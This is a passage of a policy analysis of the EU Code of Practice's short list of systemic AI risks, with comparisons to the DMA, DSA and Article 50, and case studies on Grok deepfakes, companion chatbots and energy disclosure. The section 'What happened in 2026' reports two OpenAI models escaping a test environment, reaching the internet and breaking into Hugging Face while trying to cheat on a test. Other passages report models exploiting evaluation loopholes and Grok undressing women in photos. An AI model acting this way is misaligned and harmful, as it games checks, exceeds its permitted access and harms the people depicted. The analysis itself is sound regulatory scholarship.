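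### The Digital Markets Act

The DMA is the least relevant of the laws the drafters named. It limits the power of "gatekeepers", large companies that run services such as app stores and search engines, which many businesses need to reach customers. For example, it requires gatekeepers to treat competitors fairly.

CDT points out that the DMA requires no assessment of fundamental rights. The DMA also does not list generative AI among the services it regulates. A group of EU regulators says gatekeepers must follow the DMA when they build AI into a service it covers, but this does not extend to models outside those services. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT's status as a search engine could eventually lead the Commission to designate OpenAI as a gatekeeper, although the test for gatekeepers is harder to meet.

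Even then, the DMA would do almost nothing about biased answers. It could help with two other matters in the Code's longer list, because it addresses the concentration of economic power and gives privacy some protection by restricting how gatekeepers combine personal data from different services without consent.

### The code on marking AI-generated content

Article 50 of the AI Act, which the third draft did not mention, also covers part of the gap. Since 2 August 2026, it has required builders of AI systems to tell people when they are talking to a machine, and to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Organisations must visibly label deepfakes they publish and AI-generated text they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, with some exceptions. AKOS notes that builders of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to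 add the marks.

The Commission supports these duties with a second voluntary code, on the transparency of AI-generated content. As with the EU Code, signing is optional, but organisations covered by the underlying duties must meet them whether or not they sign. 高 reports that the first list of signatories had more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI. The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is the same as for model providers.

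OpenAI marks AI-generated content with content credentials, which attach information about a file's origin, and SynthID, a watermark hidden in the content itself. Taking a screenshot can remove the credentials, but the watermark may survive. By August 2026 OpenAI had extended its system to audio and planned to add text as standards matured, although Article 50 already covers text.

Marking helps with false content, one of the examples in the Code's longer list, because a newspaper or social network can check where a suspicious video came from. But a chatbot's invented answer about a medicine is just as dangerous with a mark, and people who want to deceive can use a model whose developer ignores the rules. Marking also doesn't help with bias or privacy.

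The marking rules divide responsibility sensibly. The company whose system generates a video adds the hidden mark, because nobody can add it as reliably later, and the organisation that publishes the video adds the visible label, because it knows the audience. The Code could have divided responsibility for discrimination in the same way, with the model's provider running a general test and the tool's builder running a specific one.

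### Which harms remain uncovered

The table shows how far EU law in December 2026 covers some of the harms outside the Code's fixed list. A harm counts as "covered" if a law in force requires someone to prevent it, even if authorities enforce that law poorly. The table leaves out a provider's general duty under Article 55 because the question is whether other rules cover a harm when the provider decides the risk is not systemic.

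| Harm | Who must act, and under which rules | Cover in December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring; emotion recognition at work | Seller and user of the system, under the AI Act's bans | Covered | Exceptions, such as medical uses of emotion recognition |
| Unlawful use of personal data in training | Model provider, under the GDPR | Covered | Authorities judge each model separately |
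| Unlabelled deepfakes | Builder and publisher, under Article 50 | Covered | People who remove the marks or use non-compliant models |
| Private facts that a chatbot infers about someone | Operator of the chatbot, under the GDPR | Partly covered | The person affected rarely finds out |
| Bias in recruitment tools | Employer, under equality law; builder of the tool from December 2027 | Partly covered | No high-risk duties yet; bias that the builder cannot reasonably reduce |
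| False or harmful chatbot answers | Operators of very large services, under the DSA | Partly covered | Smaller services; ChatGPT's duties start in January 2027 and may not cover chat |
| Concentration of economic power | Gatekeepers, under the DMA | Partly covered | Generative AI is not a listed service |
| Bias in products that are not high-risk | Mainly the company offering the service, where equality law applies | Largely uncovered | No general duty to test; users cannot compare their answers with other people's |
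| Bias in a model sold to other companies | Nobody | Uncovered | The provider does not have to test for it or correct it |

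## Severity, evidence and cost as reasons for a short list

Even where no other law covers a harm, the drafters may have been right not to make assessing it compulsory. A provider has only so many people who can test a model, so testing for one risk leaves less time for others. Supporters of the short list can argue that the four specified risks are the most severe, that companies already know how to test for them, and that a longer list would have cost more and discouraged companies from signing.

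### Harms that nobody can undo

Testing before release matters most for harms that come too quickly for anyone to respond, or that nobody can reverse. Attacks with biological weapons are the clearest example, because nobody can recall a pathogen that has started to spread. Large cyber attacks and loss of control could be similar. If companies can examine only a few risks thoroughly, they should start with these rather than with harms such as poor tax advice, which a provider can correct after users complain.

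The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* turned this idea into four criteria for choosing risks, giving weight to harms that could outpace existing safeguards, set off further harms, be very difficult to reverse, or result from the actions of a few people. The final text keeps all four among its contributing characteristics. The draft also called for stricter measures against "uncertain risks of severe harm", so that a company could not dismiss a catastrophe just because its probability was unknown.

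None of these four criteria concerns probability, even though the Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. The usual way to combine them is to multiply the probability of an event by the damage it would do, which gives the expected harm. The table shows this calculation, with invented numbers, for an attack that a model makes possible and for wrong medical advice from the same model.

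| | Attack, lower estimate | Attack, higher estimate | Wrong medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm in a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5 million for each user |
| Scale | 100,000 deaths | 100,000 deaths | 100 million users |
| Expected deaths a year | 10 | 100 | 20 |
| Share that testing prevents | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Expected deaths prevented a year | 1 | 10 | 10 |

On the lower estimate, the attack does half as much harm as the wrong medical advice, and on the higher one it does five times as much. Experts can easily disagree by a factor of ten about an event that has never happened, so severity alone cannot show that the specified risks are larger than the others.

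The last row is more relevant to a code, because testing is meant to prevent harm. Testers can observe an everyday failure thousands of times and check whether a correction works, which they cannot do with a catastrophe. In this example, that advantage makes testing for wrong medical advice as useful as testing for the attack, even on the higher estimate.

A defender of the short list could reply that the worst attacks would be far larger. If an attack would kill ten million people, a 1 in 10,000 chance of one each year would mean 1,000 expected deaths a year, 50 times the figure for medical advice. Society might also never fully recover. These are good reasons to list weapons despite the low probability of an attack, but they justify leaving other risks off only if companies cannot test for those as well.

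Slow harms can also be harder to reverse than they look. A provider can correct a biased model only after somebody notices the bias, and in the hiring example no single employer is likely to notice it. Correction may be impossible if the provider has published the model's weights. In the latest *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that developers cannot recall a model after releasing its weights.

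The four criteria would also produce a somewhat different list. Hugging Face mentioned the worldwide computer outage that followed a failure at the security company CrowdStrike in 2024, and warned that faults in AI-written code could cause similar ones. Such an outage would happen quickly, would spread from system to system and could start with a single error. Yet the second draft listed major accidents and dependence on a few models only as additional risks, and the final text does not make them compulsory either. Manipulation is on the compulsory list, although it often works slowly and people can later change their minds.

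### What companies already know how to test

The *Second Draft* also used three practical criteria:

- Coverage: major international documents recognise the risk, such as the G7 countries' code of conduct for AI developers or reports by the OECD and a United Nations advisory body.
- Assessability: methods for assessing the risk exist or could reasonably be developed, and the model's provider can use them in a meaningful way.
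- Established practice: some providers, scientists or others have already shown that they can assess aspects of the risk.

These criteria support a second argument for a short list. Requiring a company to assess a risk is useful only if the company has a way to assess it. Otherwise, the requirement produces reports that nobody can check. Assessment methods exist for only some risks, so the compulsory list should contain only those.

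Hugging Face objected in December 2024 that this approach favours the risks large developers have chosen to study. Several of these developers had already published safety policies on the same topics as the draft list, which made those topics easy to agree on. But it said a few companies had selected and measured these risks "without external scrutiny or scientific consensus". Hugging Face wanted independent researchers, perhaps coordinated by the Act's scientific panel, to define the risks using information supplied by developers.

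The wording of the criteria partly meets this objection, because work by scientists counts as well as work by companies. In its comments on the first draft, CDT Europe, CDT's Brussels-based sister organisation, cited studies of bias in hiring, medicine and dialect. Discrimination therefore had an established body of research, even if companies had paid it less attention.

The drafters evidently agreed that discrimination met these criteria, since it was one of the five risks they used them to choose in the second draft. So the criteria cannot explain why they dropped it from the list three months later. The final text's list of characteristics includes none of the three practical criteria.

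Hugging Face's concern about company influence becomes more serious over time. CDT Europe noted that providers would prioritize the risks the Code named. If companies then develop better tests for those risks, they will look even more suitable for the list at the next review, while other risks will still lack established methods. The experts who led the drafting recommended regular reviews, such as every two years, but a review that used the same criteria could confirm the existing list.

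Companies also argued for a shorter list on the grounds that some risks are hard to assess. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* proposed moving harmful manipulation to the list of risks that companies are only encouraged to consider. It argued that manipulation depends heavily on the product built around a model, and that the Act already bans manipulative AI systems. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to the economy ministry on 8 April 2025, according to an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025).

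The drafters removed discrimination from the list partly because other rules covered it, but they kept manipulation. That reason applied more strongly to manipulation, because the Act's ban on harmful manipulation was already in force at the time, while its high-risk rules, which deal with discrimination in recruitment, are still not in force.

Researchers can measure part of the risk in the model itself, though Microsoft was right that context matters. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment with almost 77,000 people in which conversations with AI models shifted opinions on policy issues by about 12 percentage points. The results suggest that every tenfold increase in training compute adds around 1.8 points to a model's persuasiveness. If that trend holds, a model at the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations would shift opinions by only about 3.6 points more than one trained with 10^23,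 the Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models.

### Critics who called the named risks theoretical

CDT Europe argued that the first draft focused on "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" at the expense of harms already happening. It saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to the danger from weapons or cyber attacks, compared with existing technology. Discrimination came last on the list, and privacy and sexual images were missing from it, despite considerable research on all three. It called this order "backwards" and proposed ranking the risks from least to most speculative.

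In December 2024 Hugging Face described biological and similar weapons as a remote concern and loss of control as speculative. In its March 2025 comments on the third draft, it accepted cyber offence as a concrete risk with plausible scenarios that companies could measure. It rejected the draft's other three risks, citing a study that found no immediate biological risk from the models of the time. It considered loss of control, as the draft defined it, "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. It also complained that much of the research behind this concern came from companies that profit when people think their models are powerful.

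Bengio and colleagues give a more detailed account, based on evidence published before December 2025. The table compares their findings for risks on and off the Code's compulsory list.

| Harm | On the compulsory list? | Evidence up to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Yes | Criminals and state-linked groups used AI in attacks; in a competition, an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software |
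| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Several developers could not rule out that new models would help novices; practical obstacles may still stop them |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes | Clear effects in experiments, but little evidence of widespread or effective use outside them |
| Loss of control | Yes | Models lacked the necessary abilities but were getting better in relevant areas |
| Scams, blackmail and sexual images | No | Well documented, but without reliable figures on how common they are |
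| False or misleading answers | No | Documented, and still too frequent for many high-stakes uses |
| Discrimination and loss of privacy | No | Not covered in the 2026 edition |

The last row reflects the report's scope, not the amount of evidence. The 2025 edition covered bias and privacy, but its successor focuses on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves these harms to other assessments. Anyone who cites the newer edition to show that experts worry more about the Code's four risks is therefore relying partly on that choice of scope.

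For the other harms, the Code's compulsory list did not match the strength of the evidence in 2025. It left out sexual images and scams, which were among the best-documented harms, but included loss of control, which, as Bengio and colleagues use the term, the models of the time could not yet cause.

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of a test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which had compared loss of control to science fiction 16 months earlier. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, called the incident the first documented case of its kind and reported that the models were trying to cheat on the test. Bengio and colleagues had already noted that models were exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often.

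Whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. Under the final Code, people lose control of a model when they can no longer "reliably direct" it, and OpenAI had plainly not directed its models to attack another company. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for systems that nobody controls and that people have no clear way to regain control of. A company that can still switch its model off after a break-in has not lost control in that sense. Hugging Face could also say that it was criticising the third draft's definition, which required a large-scale threat.

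The incident still shows that a model can cause harm outside its developer's systems without a human attacker. It also shows that two of the specified risks are connected, because a model that is better at breaking into computers is harder to confine.

In November 2026, according to Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to the EU's leaders that the year had brought a "seismic shift" in systemic risk. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell supported them. The organisations cited the dangerous cyberattack capabilities of the latest models, above all Anthropic's Mythos, and incidents in which AI systems had attacked European computer systems. They were campaigning for stricter enforcement and had reason to stress the danger, but OpenAI has confirmed the July break-in, and the Commission has asked both OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents.

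These events make the criticism made in 2024 much weaker for cyber offence and loss of control. They add little to the evidence on manipulation or biological weapons, which still comes mainly from experiments, tests and expert judgement. They also don't make discrimination or sexual images any less common. CDT Europe underestimated some of the named risks, but that doesn't affect its evidence for the risks it wanted to add.

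Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Hugging Face had suggested moving biological and other weapons, manipulation and loss of control to the second list at least until a review two years later. If the drafters had agreed, signatories would have had no automatic duty to assess loss of control at the time of the July incident.

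The drafters were therefore right to include a serious risk before they had conclusive evidence. But this makes it harder to justify leaving other risks off the short list for lack of evidence. In 2025 there was already better evidence for discrimination than for loss of control, and the Code's recitals endorse the precautionary principle for risks that companies cannot yet assess fully.

### The cost of a longer list

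Assessing a risk properly takes specialists, computing time and often outside evaluators. The *Second Draft* acknowledged the "significant workload and costs" of many methods and encouraged companies to share them. If each risk that companies must assess takes resources away from the others, a longer list could make companies less thorough about the most dangerous ones.

The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the chapter. Their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, gives OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models covered.

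That assumption weakens the argument from cost. If the chapter applies only to companies such as OpenAI and Google, they can afford to assess a fifth risk. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Testing a model on pairs of CVs that differ only in the name would cost very little compared with that, and probably much less than finding out whether the model can help a novice build a weapon.

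The cost argument is stronger if the assumption is wrong. Hugging Face doubted the estimate because small teams were increasingly building models close to the best, often with the help of openly available ones. It thought these teams could afford to test for cyber risks by working together. It saw no scientific consensus on how to test well for the other three specified risks, so a small developer would have no accepted method to copy. On this view, risks without agreed test methods cost more to assess than risks with them, and dropping discrimination saved less than dropping manipulation or loss of control would have.

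The *Second Draft* suggested that if the number of providers grew, the Code might need several levels of commitments, with a focus on the models that pose the greatest risks. The final chapter allows simplified procedures for small and medium-sized companies. Both approaches reduce the burden on small developers without shortening the list of risks for large ones.

Risk assessments also take up the regulator's time, because AI Office staff have to read what companies submit. The experts wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. According to Stan, the evaluation unit had 36 when the Commission's powers took effect. So few people could hardly check thorough assessments of a dozen risks for every advanced model, but one additional risk would be a much smaller burden.

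The drafters could also have asked for less work on each additional risk. The *Second Draft* recognised that a provider can sometimes assess a risk without being able to reduce it. For discrimination, the provider could have run a general test without risk tiers, which would have taken a fraction of the work of a full assessment.

### Who signed, and why others refused

The argument that a short list would increase uptake depends on companies being more likely to sign a code that resembles what they already do. A code that few companies sign helps neither the companies nor the AI Office, so it may be worth leaving out some risks to gain more signatures.

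Euronews (2025) reported 26 early signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Anthropic. It also listed Elon Musk's xAI, which had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list did not include Meta or the large Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

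The number of signatures is weak evidence about the choice of risks, because many signatories, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, probably have no model that falls under the Safety and Security chapter, so a longer list of systemic risks would have meant no extra work for them. Only the decisions of the largest developers are useful evidence.

Meta refused to sign the Code despite its short list of risks. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, mainly objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He did not mention the four risks. His second complaint could include them, but it is too general to show that Meta objected to any particular one.

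xAI accepted only the Safety and Security chapter. In a statement quoted in Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*, the company said that it supported AI safety, but called the copyright rules an "over-reach" and other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation. The chapter's list of risks evidently did not deter xAI, which fits the view that companies can easily accept a list close to their existing policies. But this doesn't show that xAI would have rejected a list that included discrimination.

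Other reactions in July 2025 also concerned matters other than the shorter list. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign and welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. BSA (2025), which represents software companies including Microsoft, praised the final text's flexibility, its protection of trade secrets and its "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act". The last phrase might refer partly to the shorter list, but BSA did not say so.

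Microsoft's decision to sign the Code is the best evidence on whether one more risk would have stopped a company from signing. In April 2025 Microsoft asked for manipulation to be taken off the compulsory list. The drafters refused, and it signed anyway. Discrimination might have met more resistance, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one provider's policy that includes "bias and unlawful discrimination" among potential systemic risks.

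Losing a signatory also matters less here than it would for a purely voluntary code, because Article 55 binds providers even if they refuse to sign. The drafters therefore had less reason to make concessions than drafters of a code that binds only its signatories.

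## Four harms the Code mentions but does not single out

A short list matters less if other rules deal with the harms it leaves out, or if listing those harms would not have prevented them. Events since the Code appeared make it possible to check this for four examples from its longer list: sexual images made without consent, damage to mental health, environmental harm, and concentration of power. Signatories must consider all four when they search for systemic risks, but must assess only those they judge to be systemic.

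### Sexual images and the Grok case

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Grok often complied and posted the result as a public reply. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*.

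Gadget Review's *EU Probe Targets Grok Over 3 Million Sexual Deepfakes* reports over 3 million images in under two weeks, including more than 23,000 that depicted children. This higher figure includes men and children as well as women. The campaign group extrapolated it from a sample, and the number for children is especially uncertain because they appeared in fewer than 1% of the images.

X restricted Grok only after a public outcry, according to Gadget Review. It did so within weeks, which suggests the problem was not technically hard to fix. A tester could have found it before release by submitting photographs of consenting adults and counting how often Grok undressed them.

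xAI had already signed the Safety and Security chapter, so it had to consider such images for any model under the chapter, but it could still conclude that they were not a systemic risk.

The main obstacle is that a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes services that undress people in ordinary portraits, with the first few pictures free to anyone who gives an email address. Such services existed years before the Grok case and do not need a frontier model. Grok made the practice much easier and more public, mainly because xAI had built Grok into a large social network. Even on the reading that compares levels of risk, xAI could argue that the increase in risk came from distribution and weak safeguards, not from advanced capabilities.

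The harm has most of the Code's contributing characteristics. It grew with Grok's reach and spread within days, a few users could harm many people, and nobody can reliably delete every copy of an image. But these cannot make up for a missing essential characteristic, so the Code's test can exclude a harm that is fast, widespread and hard to reverse.

The chapter might not have covered the image generator, because a chatbot can pass requests for pictures to a separate, smaller model. In that case, adding sexual images to the compulsory list would not have helped.

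### Who acted on Grok, and under which law

The Commission opened its case under the Digital Services Act (DSA) because X is a very large platform. The investigation began on 26 January and concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) identifies the legal basis as Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which require such assessments and measures. Gadget Review puts the maximum fine at 6% of global revenue.

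Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, and Ireland's data protection authority opened one under the GDPR. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The Commission could not yet use the AI Act against xAI as a model provider because its enforcement powers did not begin until August.

The DSA case is a reason to doubt that naming the harm in the Code would have been enough. The DSA lists illegal content as a risk, and Article 34 requires platforms to assess such risks before launching a function likely to have a critical impact on them. If the Commission's suspicions are correct, X neglected a risk named in a binding law that carries large fines. A voluntary code that nobody could yet enforce is unlikely to have been a stronger deterrent.

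Still, if the chapter covered the model, a compulsory entry in the Code would have required xAI to test the model itself, set a limit for this harm, and send the AI Office its results around the time of release. The AI Office could then have compared those results with what happened in January. Under the actual Code, xAI might have needed only to describe its search for risks.

Testing is harder for child sexual abuse material, because producing it is a crime in many countries, even to test a safeguard. In November 2025 the British government proposed a law to let authorised testers check whether models can produce it. Without such permission, a company can still check for warning signs, for example by testing whether the model sexualises photographs of adults and whether its filters recognise children in photographs. Those tests could have revealed much of what went wrong with Grok.

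### The ban added to the AI Act

EU legislators responded by banning nudification apps in the July 2026 law amending the AI Act. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the new provisions. One forbids anyone to sell, put into service or use an AI system that generates or alters realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activities without that person's consent. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and must cover the particular image or alteration, so posting a holiday photograph does not count as consent to such an alteration of it. A second provision bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

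Almost any image generator could produce fake nude pictures of people if its developer took no precautions. Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers may not put systems on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. The ban therefore affects general image tools as well as apps made for undressing people, but providers can still sell general tools that have good safeguards.

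The ban is stronger than an entry in the Code would have been. A company cannot avoid it by deciding that the risk is not systemic, and it applies however much computing went into a model. The small apps that Köver describes would not have come under the Safety and Security chapter. Jarovsky puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €700 million, compared with €300 million for breaking the rules for model providers.

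Enforcement may be uneven. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports a warning from 81 members of the European Parliament that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lack a proper framework for enforcing the ban. *Neural Network* (Stephenson Harwood, 2026) reports that the amending law centralises oversight of AI systems built on general-purpose models in the AI Office. That should help with a product like Grok, whose developer also makes the underlying model. A small app by an unknown company is more likely to fall to national authorities, and its operator may be outside the EU and hard to find.

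The ban also came eleven months after the images, and no fine can remove them. A test before release would have helped the people in them more than even the strictest penalty afterwards.

### Companion chatbots and mental health

A companion chatbot is a program that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some products, such as Replika and Character.AI, are designed for this purpose, but many people use general chatbots such as ChatGPT in the same way.

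The best-known evidence of harm comes from lawsuits in the United States. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, of Florida, sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts during months of conversation. OpenAI denied causing his death. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle the Garcia case in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

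OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users the company reported at the time. A single fault in the model's behaviour could affect that many people. The estimate is not evidence that ChatGPT made anyone worse, since many of these people would have had such thoughts anyway and some may have found the conversation helpful.

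Studies of ordinary users give mixed results. In 2025, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. The researchers assigned participants to versions and topics but not to amounts of use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Both findings may be right if short conversations help most people while heavy use harms a minority.

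### Why one user at a time does not count as manipulation

The Code's definition of harmful manipulation covers only strategic manipulation that targets large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. This excludes the manipulation of a teenager who confides in a chatbot. It also excludes unplanned harm, such as when a model that learned to please its users agrees with a desperate person's worst thoughts.

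The word "targeting" suggests an effort directed at a large population, so it may not cover the same accident happening separately to many people, even if a provider has millions of such users.

Deliberate tactics fit the Code's entry on harmful manipulation more closely. De Freitas and colleagues found that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with emotional pressure, such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. A company that designed such replies to keep millions of people talking would arguably be targeting a large population through persuasion. The AI Office could treat that as harmful manipulation, but the entry would still not cover a model that reinforces a delusion because it tends to agree with users.

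Damage to mental health could instead qualify through the search for other risks, but it is debatable whether this harm is specific to high-impact capabilities. People can become attached to machines without advanced AI. In the 1960s, some confided in ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned their statements into questions. But a model that remembers earlier conversations, imitates affection convincingly and can talk for hours could be considerably more dangerous.

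Companies can test for this harm by simulating long conversations with a vulnerable user and having clinicians judge the answers. When OpenAI published its estimate, it also reported that an updated model's answers fell short of the company's standards 65% to 80% less often in such conversations. The Code lists suitable ways to gather evidence, including interviews and surveys on how models affect vulnerable groups, but only for risks that a provider has identified as systemic.

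The Code is more explicit about what a signatory must do after a death. The text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces requires a signatory to report to the AI Office within 10 days of learning that its model was involved in someone's death, and within 15 days for serious harm to mental health. This applies even if the involvement was indirect or the signatory only reasonably suspects that the model led to the harm. The signatory must later explain which of the model's outputs contributed and how. It could therefore have to investigate a user's suicide in detail even if it had dismissed mental health as a systemic risk before release.

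### Which rules apply to companions

Europe's clearest enforcement so far has been under data protection law. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million for processing personal data without a valid legal basis and failing to check users' ages. The decision protected children to some extent, but it did not concern what the chatbot said to them.

The AI Act's ban on manipulation is broader than the Code in one respect, because it covers techniques that distort the behaviour of a single person. Those techniques must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive, and must cause or be likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers exploiting people's age or disability. These rules could apply to a companion app that pressures lonely teenagers into staying online. They are less suited to a general chatbot that, for lack of adequate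 testing, responds badly to a person in crisis.

California went further with a law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts and must regularly remind known child users that the chatbot is a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue. As with recruitment tools, the duty falls on the company that runs the service, which may be unable to correct a tendency in someone else's model.

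The EU has no comparable rule for companions. According to Uuk, members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, discussed on 16 November 2026 whether to work on companions or on AI agents. Any advice the forum gives on companions will come well after the first lawsuits. The forum also elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera, a leading critic of the Code's third draft, as one of its two chairs.

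Adding mental health to the compulsory list would probably have made a real difference, because the largest providers run their own chatbots, so they see how people use them and can change both the model and the product. They would have had to test long conversations before release and justify the remaining risk to the AI Office, though each company would still have set its own limit on that risk.

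### Energy use and the environment

*Energy and resource efficiency*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, cites International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used up to 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and that their demand will double by 2030. Data centres also run video streaming, online shops and other services, so only part of this demand comes from general-purpose AI.

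Energy use is the only one of the four harms with its own reporting duty under the Act. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* explains that Annex XI requires providers to document the "known or estimated" energy consumption of their general-purpose models. Providers use the Code's standard documentation form to report the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, and the amount of computation a model needs for a benchmark task after training.

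The form lets a provider enter "N/A" for training energy if it cannot estimate it because a supplier of computing or hardware has withheld critical information. The provider must then state what is missing. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act, objected immediately. *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that he considered the exemption a violation of the Act and urged the Commission to correct it before approving the Code.

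The Act strongly supports Lagodinsky's reading. Annex XI lets a provider that does not know its model's energy consumption base the figure on the computing resources used. A provider nearly always knows roughly how many chips it rented and for how long. If it used 10,000 chips for 100 days and each drew about one kilowatt, training took around 24,000 megawatt-hours, plus cooling. That estimate might be wrong by a large margin, but it would be much more useful to a regulator than "N/A". Giving a range would answer the objection that false precision is worse than an honest blank.

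### What the public can find out

Providers prepare the form for the authorities and do not have to publish it. Some companies release figures of their own choosing. Google, for example, said in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, about as much as watching television for nine seconds. The figure excluded training, images, video and long tasks by AI agents.

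Each prompt uses little electricity, but together they can exceed what training used. At Google's per-prompt figure, a billion prompts a day would consume about 88 gigawatt-hours a year. If training had taken 50 gigawatt-hours, everyday use would exceed that within seven months. Yet the form covers only computation for everyday use, which an outsider cannot convert into electricity without knowing the hardware.

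*AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) traces this gap to the negotiations on the Act, which weakened the European Parliament's environmental proposals, especially those on risk assessments and the energy used to run models. The European Environment Agency, quoted by Enlit, similarly argues that the current rules mainly deal with training, while most everyday use takes place on commercial models whose energy data nobody outside the company can see.

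Data about the buildings are scarce too. In *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports has complained under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information, that EU rules keep the energy and water use of individual data centres secret. A resident might therefore be unable to find out, under either the AI Act or the rules on data centres, how much water a local data centre takes from a river.

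### The Ombudswoman's decision

In October 2025, Lagodinsky took his complaint to the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration by EU institutions. He argued that the exemption made the Act's transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

The Commission had told the complainant that it could decide only whether the Code as a whole was adequate. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to justify that position and to address the substance of the complaint about energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. She opened the inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*.

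The Commission's position has consequences beyond energy. If the Commission can only accept or reject the whole Code, it has no direct way to correct one line in a form, even if that line clearly contradicts the Act. Rejecting a code that most large developers have signed would be a drastic response to one missing number, so in practice errors would remain until the next review.

Lagodinsky had also suggested that the Commission give the Code general validity, but the July 2026 amendments removed that option during the inquiry.

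The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announced the inquiry's closure on 8 October. Anjinho encouraged the Commission to act, but an Ombudsman cannot order it to do so. Her encouragement alone does not remove "N/A" from the form.

The Commission has begun work on a more permanent solution. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) reports that the Commission consulted developers from April to mid-May on a study of AI's energy use. Digital Watch adds that the study covers everyday use as well as training, and could lead to a common measurement method and an energy label. A label would help a hospital choose between two models, because it cannot compare their energy use from a document that only the authorities see.

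Adding the environment to the compulsory risks would have been an awkward way to achieve this. The Code defines risk tiers mainly by what a model can do, and two equally capable models can use very different amounts of electricity. No single model is likely to use enough electricity to make its release unacceptable, even if all models together strain a country's grid. Complete, public figures in a standard unit would be more useful than 15 separate assessments of whether a given model endangers the climate.

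### What concentration of power could mean

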